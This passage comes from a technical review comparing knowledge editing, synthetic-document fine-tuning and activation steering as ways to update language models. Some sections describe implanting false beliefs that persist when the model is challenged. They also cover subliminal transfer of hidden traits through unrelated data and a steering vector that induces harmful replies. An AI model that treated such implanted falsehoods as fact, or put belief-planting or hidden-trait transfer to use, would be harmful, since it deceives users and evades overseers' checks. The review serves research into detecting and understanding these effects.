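The learning rate that ROME and MEMIT use to search for the target value makes the problem worse. Ye and colleagues found that this rate, 0.5, produces vectors far larger than the model's normal activations. They lowered it to 0.01 and allowed 100 steps instead of 25. On Llama, this reduced the wrong answers more than MEMIT-LTI did, a version of MEMIT with three extra loss terms meant to do the same. Some of the poor results in earlier work may therefore come from these settings rather than from editing itself.

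### When the model can reason in its answer

Most of these tests either have the model complete a sentence or compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Ye and colleagues also asked the edited models the consequence questions in the normal chat format, with no instruction to reason. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rated each reply from 0 to 5 for how well it reasoned from the new fact. The table gives average ratings, rescaled to 0–100.

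| Model | Untouched | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8 | 33 | 25 | 50 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 18 | 10 | 55 | 52 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 17 | 22 | 65 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 50 | 43 | 66 | 61 |

The ROME and MEMIT edits that had caused many errors about other facts led to many sensible answers here. The judge's scores correlated closely (0.88) with human ratings on 100 replies. For ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, most replies used the new fact fully or not at all. The judge gave 57% of them the top rating and 24% a zero, which usually means that the model answered from the old fact.

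Ye and colleagues argue that stronger models do better because they are more able to combine what they know. Scores do rise with model strength, but slowly. Qwen1.5-0.5B scored 47 with MEMIT, only 13 or 14 points below a model with about eighteen times as many weights. Four models from three families are also too few to separate reasoning ability from other differences between the models.

The ratings may also be too high in some cases. One edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil. When asked where that language is official, the edited model described the work as a Tamil epic poem, then correctly listed places where Tamil is official. The reply follows from the edit, except for the invented claim that the work is an epic poem. Meng and colleagues had already warned that edited models generate plausible new facts that have no basis.

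### Has the edit generalised?

We can't tell from these results whether the edit generalises or the reasoning makes up for an edit that doesn't. Ye and colleagues changed the prompt format between the two kinds of test, let the model write freely, and switched from comparing probabilities to using a judge. They didn't test the same chat questions with reasoning forbidden. The earlier measurements also don't include the share of questions the model got right, so we can't say how much accuracy rose.

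*MQuAKE* offers a cleaner comparison on this point, because it tested edited models on the same questions with and without written reasoning. The models did better with written reasoning, which supports the view that it accounts for much of their success. Once a reply states that Hughes comes from Philadelphia, the model still has to recall which food the city is famous for, but it could do that before the edit. The edit itself therefore only has to work on paraphrases of the edited question.

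Models also tend to reason step by step when they use ordinary, unedited facts. Among Qwen3.5-9B's correct replies to the multi-step questions, Ye and colleagues found step-by-step reasoning in 75% of those from the untouched model and 81% of those from the ROME-edited model. It would be unfair to require an edited model to reach a consequence without intermediate steps when the untouched model usually doesn't. Comparing written answers is the right way to test whether the edited model behaves like one that learned the fact from text.

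But reasoning probably helps only if it mentions the edited subject, because a ROME edit takes effect when the subject's name produces its key. When asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, the model can write "Prince" and then use the edited fact. Without written steps, Prince's name never appears, and Llama-3-8B got no questions of this kind right in Park and Jo's test. However, GPT-2 XL got 38% of them right in the RippleEdits test, so the edit must sometimes take effect another way.

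A question about Nicholas Carminowe's siblings gives the model no cue to recall Prince. Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits facts in only one direction, so linking the Space Needle to Seattle and Seattle to the Space Needle takes two edits. An edit's logical consequences often depend on the reverse direction. The questions that Ye and colleagues print all name the edited subject, so their good results don't show that reasoning solves this problem.

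Reasoning can also undo an edit. Ye and colleagues give an example of a reply rated zero, in which the model stated the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one.

Fu and colleagues found evidence suggesting that using a new fact is a separate skill from storing it. They put the facts in the prompt, using a search program to choose the relevant one, and trained models to reason from them. On paraphrased questions, Llama-3-8B scored 50.5% without this training, 84.0% after supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and 89.5% after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. None of these versions had the new facts in its weights, so the whole improvement came from better use of the prompt.

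### No comparison with a retrained model

None of these studies compares an edited model with one retrained on a corpus in which the fact had changed, so we can't calculate what share of retraining's effect editing recovers. Ye and colleagues' rating of 66 for ROME might be close to a retrained model's rating or far below it. Their unedited models can't replace the missing comparison, because they were rated on a fact they had never learned.

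Putting a fact in the prompt is only a rough substitute for retraining the model with it. In the test by Shenfeld and colleagues, prompting worked far better than further training on the same articles, and a retrained model could perform anywhere between the two.

Researchers would also have to decide what to change in the corpus. If they replaced only the sentences saying that Hughes came from London, the corpus would still describe a London childhood, and the retrained model might become as inconsistent as the edited one. If they also rewrote everything that depends on Hughes's origin, the corpus would state many of the consequences outright, while the edited model would get a single sentence. Any gap between the two models would then come partly from the amount of information and partly from the method. A fair experiment would need both versions of the corpus, and could begin with small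 models like the hundreds that Yang and Park trained on facts about cities.

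## Do implanted facts hold up as learned facts do?

When a model learns a fact in ordinary training, it infers the fact's consequences, uses the fact in tasks that never mention it, and often keeps to it when a user objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested implanted facts for these properties directly, which avoids the need for a retrained model as a comparison. They use *belief depth* to mean the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one from pretraining. "Belief" here is shorthand for measurable behaviour and activations.

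Belief depth has three parts. The first is generality, which is whether the model uses the implanted fact in related contexts. The second is robustness, which is whether it keeps to the fact when challenged or after longer reasoning. The third is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for statements it already treats as true.

### The claims and the three methods

The researchers implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and grouped the claims by how plausible each would seem to the model before implantation.

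| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | 5 | The US government abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Event before they end | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and uses it to seal its own cracks |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance; cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F |

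Each claim came with a multi-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. In the Kansas description, the amendment passes 52% to 48%, high rural turnout explains the result, and a six-week abortion ban takes effect at once. In reality, 59% of voters rejected the amendment.

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a claim, including prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, they had Anthropic's model Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before the conversation, and kept the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they split the claim's description into single-sentence facts and applied these with AlphaEdit.

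The last method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the documents. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using LoRA and the usual next-token loss. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens each, for a total of roughly 20 million tokens per claim.

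### Using a claim that the question doesn't mention

To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks where the claim should matter indirectly. For the baking claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Claude then judged whether each reply fitted the false version of the claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous replies.

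Slocum and colleagues found that prompting and synthetic documents both produced models that used the implanted claims widely, though egregious claims carried over less well to practical tasks such as coding. AlphaEdit mostly failed. They present most scores as graphs, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the exact differences between them.

One false claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices set by ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked for the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology and finance. The model trained on documents cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. The AlphaEdit model didn't mention the claim and estimated $23.4 million. The prompted model mentioned the claim but still estimated $23 million. The judge looks for details from the false version, so it can count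 a reply as using the claim even when the claim had little visible effect on the answer.

Training on documents also makes a model raise the claim too often. One model, trained on a false account of the drug Relyvrio, brought it up when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. To reduce this, the researchers added the web pages and began each synthetic document with a tag that didn't count towards the loss. The model then learned to raise the topic mainly after the tag, but it still did so somewhat more often than the untouched model. On questions about consequences, the judge generally treated silence about the false claim as agreement with the truth, so a model that overuses a claim gets a higher score. Some of the measured generality may therefore be overuse, which isn't normal for a learned fact.

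### Warnings, debate and longer reasoning

The gap between prompting and synthetic documents was much larger in the robustness tests. In one, the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer by "what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The document-trained model still replied that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted and AlphaEdit models replied, correctly, that voters had rejected it.

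The researchers also asked models to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept their claims, except for some egregious ones, while prompted models often gave theirs up.

A model could pass such tests by pretending to believe the implanted claims. To check this, Slocum and colleagues told a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend that the claims were true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when also told to scrutinise its reasoning, so the document-trained models were doing something different from pretending.

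The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and used four methods to make it reason longer, for up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the methods consistently weakened the claims, and the model changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning texts. This may reflect current models more than the implanted facts, since developers rarely train models to question what they already know.

Search results had a much stronger effect. When a simulated web search returned a description of the truth, the document-trained models often dropped the implanted claim. When the researchers gave the untouched model search results that supported the false claim, it dropped the true claim about as often for most kinds of claim. This is the closest the study comes to testing implanted and learned facts under the same pressure.

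### Truth probes

To compare internal representations, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. A truth probe estimates the probability that the model represents a statement as true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here h is the vector of activations at the statement's last token in one layer, and w and b are the probe's parameters. The researchers fitted w and b on 200 true and false statements about unrelated topics, then applied the probe to the implanted claims. An implanted claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false.

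Claims implanted by prompting or synthetic documents usually passed the probe test, except for the most egregious ones. The prompting result is a reason for caution, because the model abandons prompted claims when challenged. The probe must therefore respond at least partly to what the model is treating as true in the current conversation.

A stricter test looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from the truth. The researchers used documents to implant 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, with the correct label for every statement, and tested it on the remaining one. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

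A probe may detect an implanted claim even when the model believes it. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than web text does, and the probe relied partly on features for what is normal or unusual. Implanting true claims in the same way was meant to remove such clues, but some may have remained. The test was easier for claims about recent events, because the model had never seen anything that contradicted them.

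### Why claims against basic knowledge stay brittle

The best predictor of success was the false answer's probability in the untouched model. On most tests, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims.

Competing evidence is one likely cause. The inverse-square law of gravity must appear throughout the pretraining data, in textbooks, worked problems and articles, and 20 million new tokens don't remove it. Most implanted claims began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while egregious ones kept getting stronger with more. One egregious claim was that programmers widely use a comment telling reviewers to ignore the code below it. With the same total amount of training, the model's agreement with this claim was 80% with 40,000 different documents and 50% with 2,000.

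The claim also conflicts with other things the model has learned. For a circular orbit under an inverse-square law, the orbital period grows with the radius r as r^{3/2}. Under an inverse-cube law, it grows as r². Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so its year would last 27 Earth years instead of 12. To make the claim consistent, the documents would have to include altered versions of much of astronomy.

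The model trained on the inverse-cube claim used the false law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text stating it. Its weights evidently still held the original law, and the request for criticism brought it back. The model more likely rejected the false law because of this competing evidence than because it discovered a contradiction by itself, since longer reasoning didn't weaken the claims, and document-trained models usually found a way to defend a claim when someone pointed out a contradiction. This remaining knowledge may also be part of what the strict probe detected.

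### Many documents and a bare edit

A bare edit uses a single sentence, whereas synthetic documents state the claim in many settings and spell out its consequences. The training loss covers every token, so the model is also trained to predict those consequences.

The training loss doesn't depend on whether a document is truthful. When the researchers began every document with a warning that its contents were false, the model's belief weakened noticeably only for the egregious claims.

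Varying the text helped more than repeating the same content. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how varied they were, with the least varied set consisting entirely of paraphrases of the original description. Results on direct questions were similar throughout, but the model used the claim much more in indirect tasks when the documents were varied. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each fact brought no consistent improvement.

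LoRA with a rank of 1 did poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten, so a very restricted weight change can store a claim if the training examples are good enough. The size of the change therefore doesn't seem to limit a bare edit. The comparison still puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because its developers designed it for short facts. A sentence about the narrow margin of the Kansas vote doesn't divide neatly into a subject and an object, and the edit can become attached to the wording around them. AlphaEdit's poor results are therefore weaker evidence about simple facts, such as where a musician comes from.

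### Did the documents cover the tests?

More varied documents are also more likely to mention the topics used in a test. If one document discussed oven temperatures and bakery safety, a question about bakery safety would no longer be an unseen variant. Slocum and colleagues conclude that variety forces the model to connect the claim with the rest of its knowledge, but their experiment changes both variety and coverage of the test topics at the same time.

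Some results are hard to explain by what the documents covered alone. The documents were in English, yet the model gave equally consistent answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The practical tasks looked nothing like the documents, and the gravity claim affected estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But a change of language or format leaves the content much the same, and the replies about Fibonacci ratios mostly repeated names and figures from the original description. A cleaner test would pick one consequence, remove every document that mentions it, train again and ask the model about it.

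When the training text covers a fact's consequences, the method achieves less by generalisation. The developer has to anticipate part of what will change, as with varied prompts in the card game. This doesn't make the comparison with ordinary training unfair, since ordinary text also states many consequences of well-known facts.

### What later training does to an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model again after updating it. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) compared how well edited and learned facts survive this further training. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL using ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, which uses a separate network to compute the edit. They then fine-tuned the model on web text, other facts, film review classification, or instruction following. For comparison, they tracked 100 unedited facts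 that the original model had predicted with high confidence.

Every edit worked at first. The model's accuracy on the unedited facts dropped from 100% to about 80% after editing and stayed there through later fine-tuning. The model generally lost more of the edited facts during that fine-tuning. It retained edits made with ROME and MEMIT worst in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning, while it retained edits made with MALMEN about as well as learned facts in three of the four. Wen and Zhang found similar results when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B to follow instructions.

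The comparison favours the learned facts, because the researchers chose ones the model was confident about. Each edited fact also had to compete with an old answer the model knew well. A less familiar learned fact might have been as fragile as the edited ones.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The table gives success rates for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a collection of factual questions, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. An edit counts as successful only if the model writes the new answer.

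| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

LoRA removed between 15% and 46% of the original score in these rows. Full fine-tuning hardly affected GPT-J but removed about three quarters of the score for AlphaEdit on the other two models. When an edit was lost, the model didn't always return to its original answer. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London.

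Cheng and colleagues also counted individual edits that worked before fine-tuning and failed afterwards. The highest share they report is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA. These counts are hard to reconcile with the success rates, which are probably more reliable. With DoRA, a variant of LoRA, the success rate for the same edits fell from 89.8% to 23.6%, yet the reported share of lost edits is zero.

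AlphaEdit's edits were usually more fragile than MEMIT's. The researchers suggest that this is because AlphaEdit writes new facts where they disturb old ones least, which is its main advantage but also lets later training overwrite them without increasing its loss. Editing also changed the model's activations much less than fine-tuning did, and edits that survived had changed them more than those that disappeared.

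The two studies had different results on whether freezing the edited layers protects an edit. Wen and Zhang found that edited facts survived as well as learned ones when they fine-tuned only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Cheng and colleagues made 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 and found a success rate of 98% after fine-tuning all the layers, but 72% after fine-tuning only the unedited ones. The results may differ because an edit responds to a key that earlier layers produce. Wen and Zhang froze those earlier layers too, while Cheng and colleagues trained every unedited layer, which can change the key so that it no longer triggers the edit.

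Neither study includes synthetic documents, but Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show that fragility is not limited to mechanistic edits, because facts learned from text can also fade. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on invented facts, with ten paraphrases of each. When they continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed. The ability to recognise a correct answer declined more slowly, and longer initial training preserved more of it. However, ten paraphrases are a small fraction of the text that supports a well-known fact.

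### Accepting both the old answer and the new one

Davidson and colleagues also changed facts that the models had already learned. One invented fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. To update such a fact, they replaced the answer in all ten paraphrases and continued training. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked for the cure. But when the researchers asked about each answer separately, the models often confirmed both, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state.

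A test that only asks for the answer would not show that the model still accepts the old one. On a test that asks it to accept the new answer and reject the old one, a model that accepts everything scores 50%, the same as guessing. The model probably accepts both because nothing in the new training text states that the old answer is wrong. For some relations this isn't a contradiction, since a disease can have two cures, but it is a clearer error for a country's capital.

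This failure doesn't distinguish an outside update from ordinary learning, because the models learned both versions of each fact from text with the same loss. News reports also tend to state a new fact without denying the old one. Synthetic documents could explicitly deny the old fact, which might prevent the failure. The multiple-choice questions that Slocum and colleagues used can't test whether this works, because they make the model choose between the old and new answers, and a model that would accept either one separately can still choose the new one every time.

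## Can a vector added to the activations replace training?

Edits and synthetic documents change a model's weights. Steering changes only its activations:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the vector of activations for one token at some layer, v is the steering vector, and α is its strength. The steering vector can be added at every token or only at some, and several layers can each have their own vector.

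A weight change is more flexible than simple steering, which always adds the same amount in the same direction. If a layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W, then changing W by ΔW adds ΔWz to the result, which varies with z. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* that even a rank-1 LoRA update, which always adds the same direction, adds an amount that depends on the input.

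How much this matters depends on the layer. After the last layer, the model computes a token's raw score as the product u·h, where u is a vector belonging to that token. If we ignore a rescaling step, steering there changes the odds between any two tokens A and B by a fixed factor:

$$\frac{P'(A)}{P'(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\; e^{\alpha\,(u_A-u_B)\cdot v}$$

If the exponent is 2, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4 on every prompt. Such a vector can make a model more likely to start its answer with a certain word, but it can't favour 11 after one question and 12 after another.

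A vector added at an earlier layer passes through the remaining layers. If the added vector αv is small, it changes the output by about αJ(h)v, where J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations h. J(h) differs between prompts, so the same vector can affect each one differently. But those differences come from computations the frozen layers could already perform.

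### Averaging or optimising the vector

A steering vector can average the activation differences between two models as well as those between opposite prompts. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, give the two-model version:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h^{\,\text{fine-tuned}}(x_i)-\bar h^{\,\text{base}}(x_i)\right)$$

Both models process the same N prompts, and the bar means an average over each prompt's tokens. Alternatively, one can optimise v directly by gradient descent, for example with the SFT loss.

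Averaging activation differences into one steering vector keeps what they have in common and loses the rest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that these vectors work more reliably when the individual differences point in similar directions. He also describes earlier findings that their effect can reverse on some inputs and often fails to carry over to different prompts.

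Meral and colleagues compared averaged and optimised vectors on image generators that other groups had improved with RL. They froze each original generator and looked for vectors that would make it behave like the RL-trained version. Averaged differences recovered between 12% and 79% of RL's gain on six models, while vectors optimised to match the trained model's predictions recovered between 90.0% and 96.3%. The gap was widest for composing several objects correctly, where averaging recovered 12.2% and optimising 95.9%. A poor result from an averaged vector is therefore weak evidence about what steering can do.

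### A function the model had never seen

The clearest direct test of steering on shifted inputs is in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated a small neural network with random weights that turns four integers into four others. No text describes this function, so a language model can't have learned it in pretraining. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the teacher, on 50,000 input-output examples. The teacher learned from supplied answers, so the test compares steering with ordinary fine-tuning, not with learning by trial and error.

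The researchers measured success with R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here yᵢ is the correct output, ŷᵢ is the model's answer, and ȳ is the average correct output. Perfect answers score 1, always answering ȳ scores 0, and answers worse than that score below 0.

The researchers optimised a steering vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 labelled examples and added it to the activations in one layer, at the last token of the prompt. They also trained a student on text from the teacher that was unrelated to the task: 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to everyday instructions, with all digits and task-related words removed. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, which were filtered in a similar way.

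The table gives R² on 3,000 test inputs, averaged over the four outputs. The linear fit is a baseline that predicts each output as a weighted sum of the inputs.

| Test inputs | Linear fit | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New integers | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 added to every integer | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Integers written as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

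The vector and the student did about equally well on new integers. On the shifted inputs, the vector lost most or all of its success, while the student kept much more. The untouched model answered in the right format on only 3 of the 3,000 inputs, so we can use an R² of 0 as the baseline for calculating how much of the teacher's gain each one recovered. The vector's share was 0.42 on new integers, 0.16 with 0.5 added and −0.27 with numbers written as words. The student's was 0.41, 0.41 and 0.33. The student was a poor copy of the teacher, but it performed almost equally well on all three kinds of input.

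Both shifts mainly test how the model processes numbers. The random network divides its inputs by 50, so adding 0.5 moves each scaled input by only 0.01 and should barely change the right answer. The main thing new to the language model is the decimal point. The vector had probably come to depend on the way integers are written.

The drop in R² to 0.11 also looks less severe when measured by average error. With 0.5 added, the vector's average error was 4.45, about the same as the linear fit's 4.48 and higher than the student's 4.14. R² squares the errors, so a few very wrong answers lower it a lot.

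The researchers chose this random network from three because it gave the strongest transfer to the student. On the other two, the student scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear fits. They tested the vector on shifted inputs only for the chosen network, so the student's advantage on such inputs might be smaller for other networks.

A second task, counting how often a letter occurs in a list of words, gave a similar result on harder instances. All the counts used for fitting were between 0 and 10. On new lists in that range, accuracy was 27.3% for the base model, 48.8% with the optimised vector and 59.8% for the best student. On lists with 11 to 15 occurrences, accuracy was 0% with the vector and 11.1% for the student. The vector may have made every number above 10 improbable, since nothing in the optimisation penalised that.

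### How unrelated text can pass on a skill

The student's success is an example of *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a trait from a teacher's text that has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They trained students on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for owls. The students developed the same preference, but only when student and teacher came from the same base model.

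A calculation about small weight changes explains why the shared start matters. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights after fine-tuning. On any prompt x, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about K(x)δ, where K(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Suppose the student takes one gradient step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between the outputs. Its weights change by

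$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,K(x)^{\top}K(x)\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert K(x)\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the prompt is about. A step towards those weights tends to give the student some of what the teacher learned. A student with a different base model has a different K, so its step has no particular relation to δ.

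Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this on letter counting. Training on the teacher's text did not help a model from another family, which scored 9.8% before and 9.5% after, though ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised its score to 80.9%. Li and colleagues' finding is consistent with this: teachers of the same origin as the student passed on more than stronger, unrelated teachers did.

The calculation gives only a direction and holds only for small changes. When Stanton and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch, students that started from the teacher's initial weights didn't agree with the teacher more than other students did, perhaps because the teacher's weights had changed so much during training. Subliminal transfer was also weak without detailed information from the teacher. In the random-function task, the student trained on the teacher's sampled words instead of its probabilities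 learned the answer format perfectly but scored an R² of 0.00.

The student is also the product of an outside update, since everything it learned came from the teacher. So the experiment compares two outside updates, and both performed far worse than the fine-tuned teacher. It supports the claim that one steering vector generalised worse than a weight change that did equally well on familiar inputs, but it doesn't show that the weight change matched training.

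### Vectors taken from fine-tuned models

Other studies are more favourable to steering. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. Cao and colleagues averaged the activation differences between such a model and its base, then added the resulting vector to the base model's activations. The steered Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful replies to about 23% of requests on one benchmark, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned model and none for the base. The vector came only from programming prompts, so the misbehaviour carried over to other subjects.

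The steered models still differed noticeably from the fine-tuned ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning lowered the share of harmful replies from 2.2% to 0.6%, while the vector taken from that fine-tuned model raised it to 20.5%. Steered models also included less irrelevant code in their replies than fine-tuned models did. The effect of steering depended heavily on α. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a low value did almost nothing, a moderate value had the largest effect, and a high value made the replies incoherent. The vector seems to have isolated one broad tendency, which the researchers could strengthen more than fine-tuning had.

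The results from image generators are better evidence of a match. Meral and colleagues selected 146 prompts on which the base generator had failed in three attempts. On a fourth attempt, their vectors recovered 97.7% of the gain from RL. For one generator, they used 188 vectors, spread over its layers and over early and late stages of generating an image, and used the same set for every prompt.

The same shift can make a generator draw different requested words correctly, and the researchers found that it works through how the generator processes the prompt. When they had the image part use the unsteered model's processing of the prompt instead, most of the gain disappeared. The shift apparently made the generator use the requested words better. But the test prompts were of the same general kind as those used for fitting, so the 90% to 96% figures mostly measure in-distribution performance.

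### How much of RL's gain in reasoning fits in a vector?

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from vectors trained with RL. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) added one vector to each layer and trained only those vectors, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Because the vectors were trained on the task, this tests whether a constant shift in the activations can produce the gain from training, but not whether a shift obtained without that training can.

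The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH. The table shows each model's score on the dataset it was not trained on. The share is the vectors' gain as a proportion of the gain from RL on all the weights.

| Model | GSM8K to MATH: all weights | Vectors | Share | MATH to GSM8K: all weights | Vectors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.8 | 48.7 | 1.20 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 1.01 |
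| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 66.0 | 61.8 | 0.89 | 82.6 | 76.4 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9 | 22.8 | 1.37 | 52.1 | 45.2 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.7 | 48.5 | 1.13 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 0.95 |

The vectors kept most of the gain when the problems changed, and on the harder dataset they often did better than full training. Some of this gain probably came from learning the answer format. The unmodified Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 0.6% of the school problems, which suggests that it rarely put its answer in the box that the reward required. The instruction-tuned Llama started from much higher scores, so answer format is less likely to explain its gains.

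*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, examined what such vectors do. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector in the last layer closed over half of the gap between the base model and full RL training on six mathematics tests. It mostly made the answer more likely to begin with "To". Putting "To" at the start of the base model's answers produced about three quarters of that vector's gain, which is more than a third of the gain from full RL training. A last-layer vector did much less in Llama, and in both models vectors in earlier layers achieved more than the last-layer one.

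The same study also tested vectors as an outside update by training them in one model and inserting them in a related model. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. The figure was 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, it was 55% from the base to the instruction-tuned version, and vectors from the mathematics version made the instruction-tuned version worse. A vector trained in one model can therefore replace much of the training in another, but not for every pair of models in the same family.

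In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They optimised 5 to 15 vectors for different kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. The base model then generated the answer while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, a classifier used the reasoning model's activations to select which vector to add to the base model's activations.

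Adding the vectors recovered about 76% of the gap on mathematics for four models trained by RL, but only 11% for four models distilled from another model's answers. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. Style could also explain the difference, because they optimised the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token, which is harder if the reasoning model has learned to write like a different model. For a model trained by distillation and then RL, the vectors recovered only about 20% of the gap, so finishing with RL isn't enough for high recovery.

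The method can't replace training either, because it needs the trained model at every token to choose the next step. That model may be necessary, since *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a vector computed from the base model's activations made the reasoning model go back and revise its work, but had no such effect in the base model.

Vectors that vary with the prompt also did better on new instructions. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to produce a steering vector from a written instruction, such as to use the syntax of the programming language C. On instructions not used in training, the vectors scored 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 2 when they depended only on the instruction, and 0.93 when the network also received the steered model's activations for the prompt. Writing the instruction in the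 prompt scored 1.09. The new instructions were requests for a topic or style, though, not harder problems.

### A changed answer or a changed computation

A steering vector can produce the right answer in two ways. It might change something the model uses in its computation, in which case later steps should reflect the change. Or it might push the model towards a particular answer, which will be wrong when the rule changes.

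In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task that separates the two. The model reads a series of moves and writes the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write these states, then changed its activations at one written state to represent the opposite bit, without changing the text.

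If the model computes with the edited bit, its next state should be the result of applying the next move to that bit. This happened in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of similar form. When the researchers replaced the next move with a different one, the model's answer changed to match. The model therefore applied the rule to the edited value.

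They then tested averaged steering vectors on two ordinary tasks, turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. They shuffled the ten examples in each prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task, then tried to restore it with a vector built from correct prompts. For comparison, they replaced the last token's activations with those from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one.

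| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
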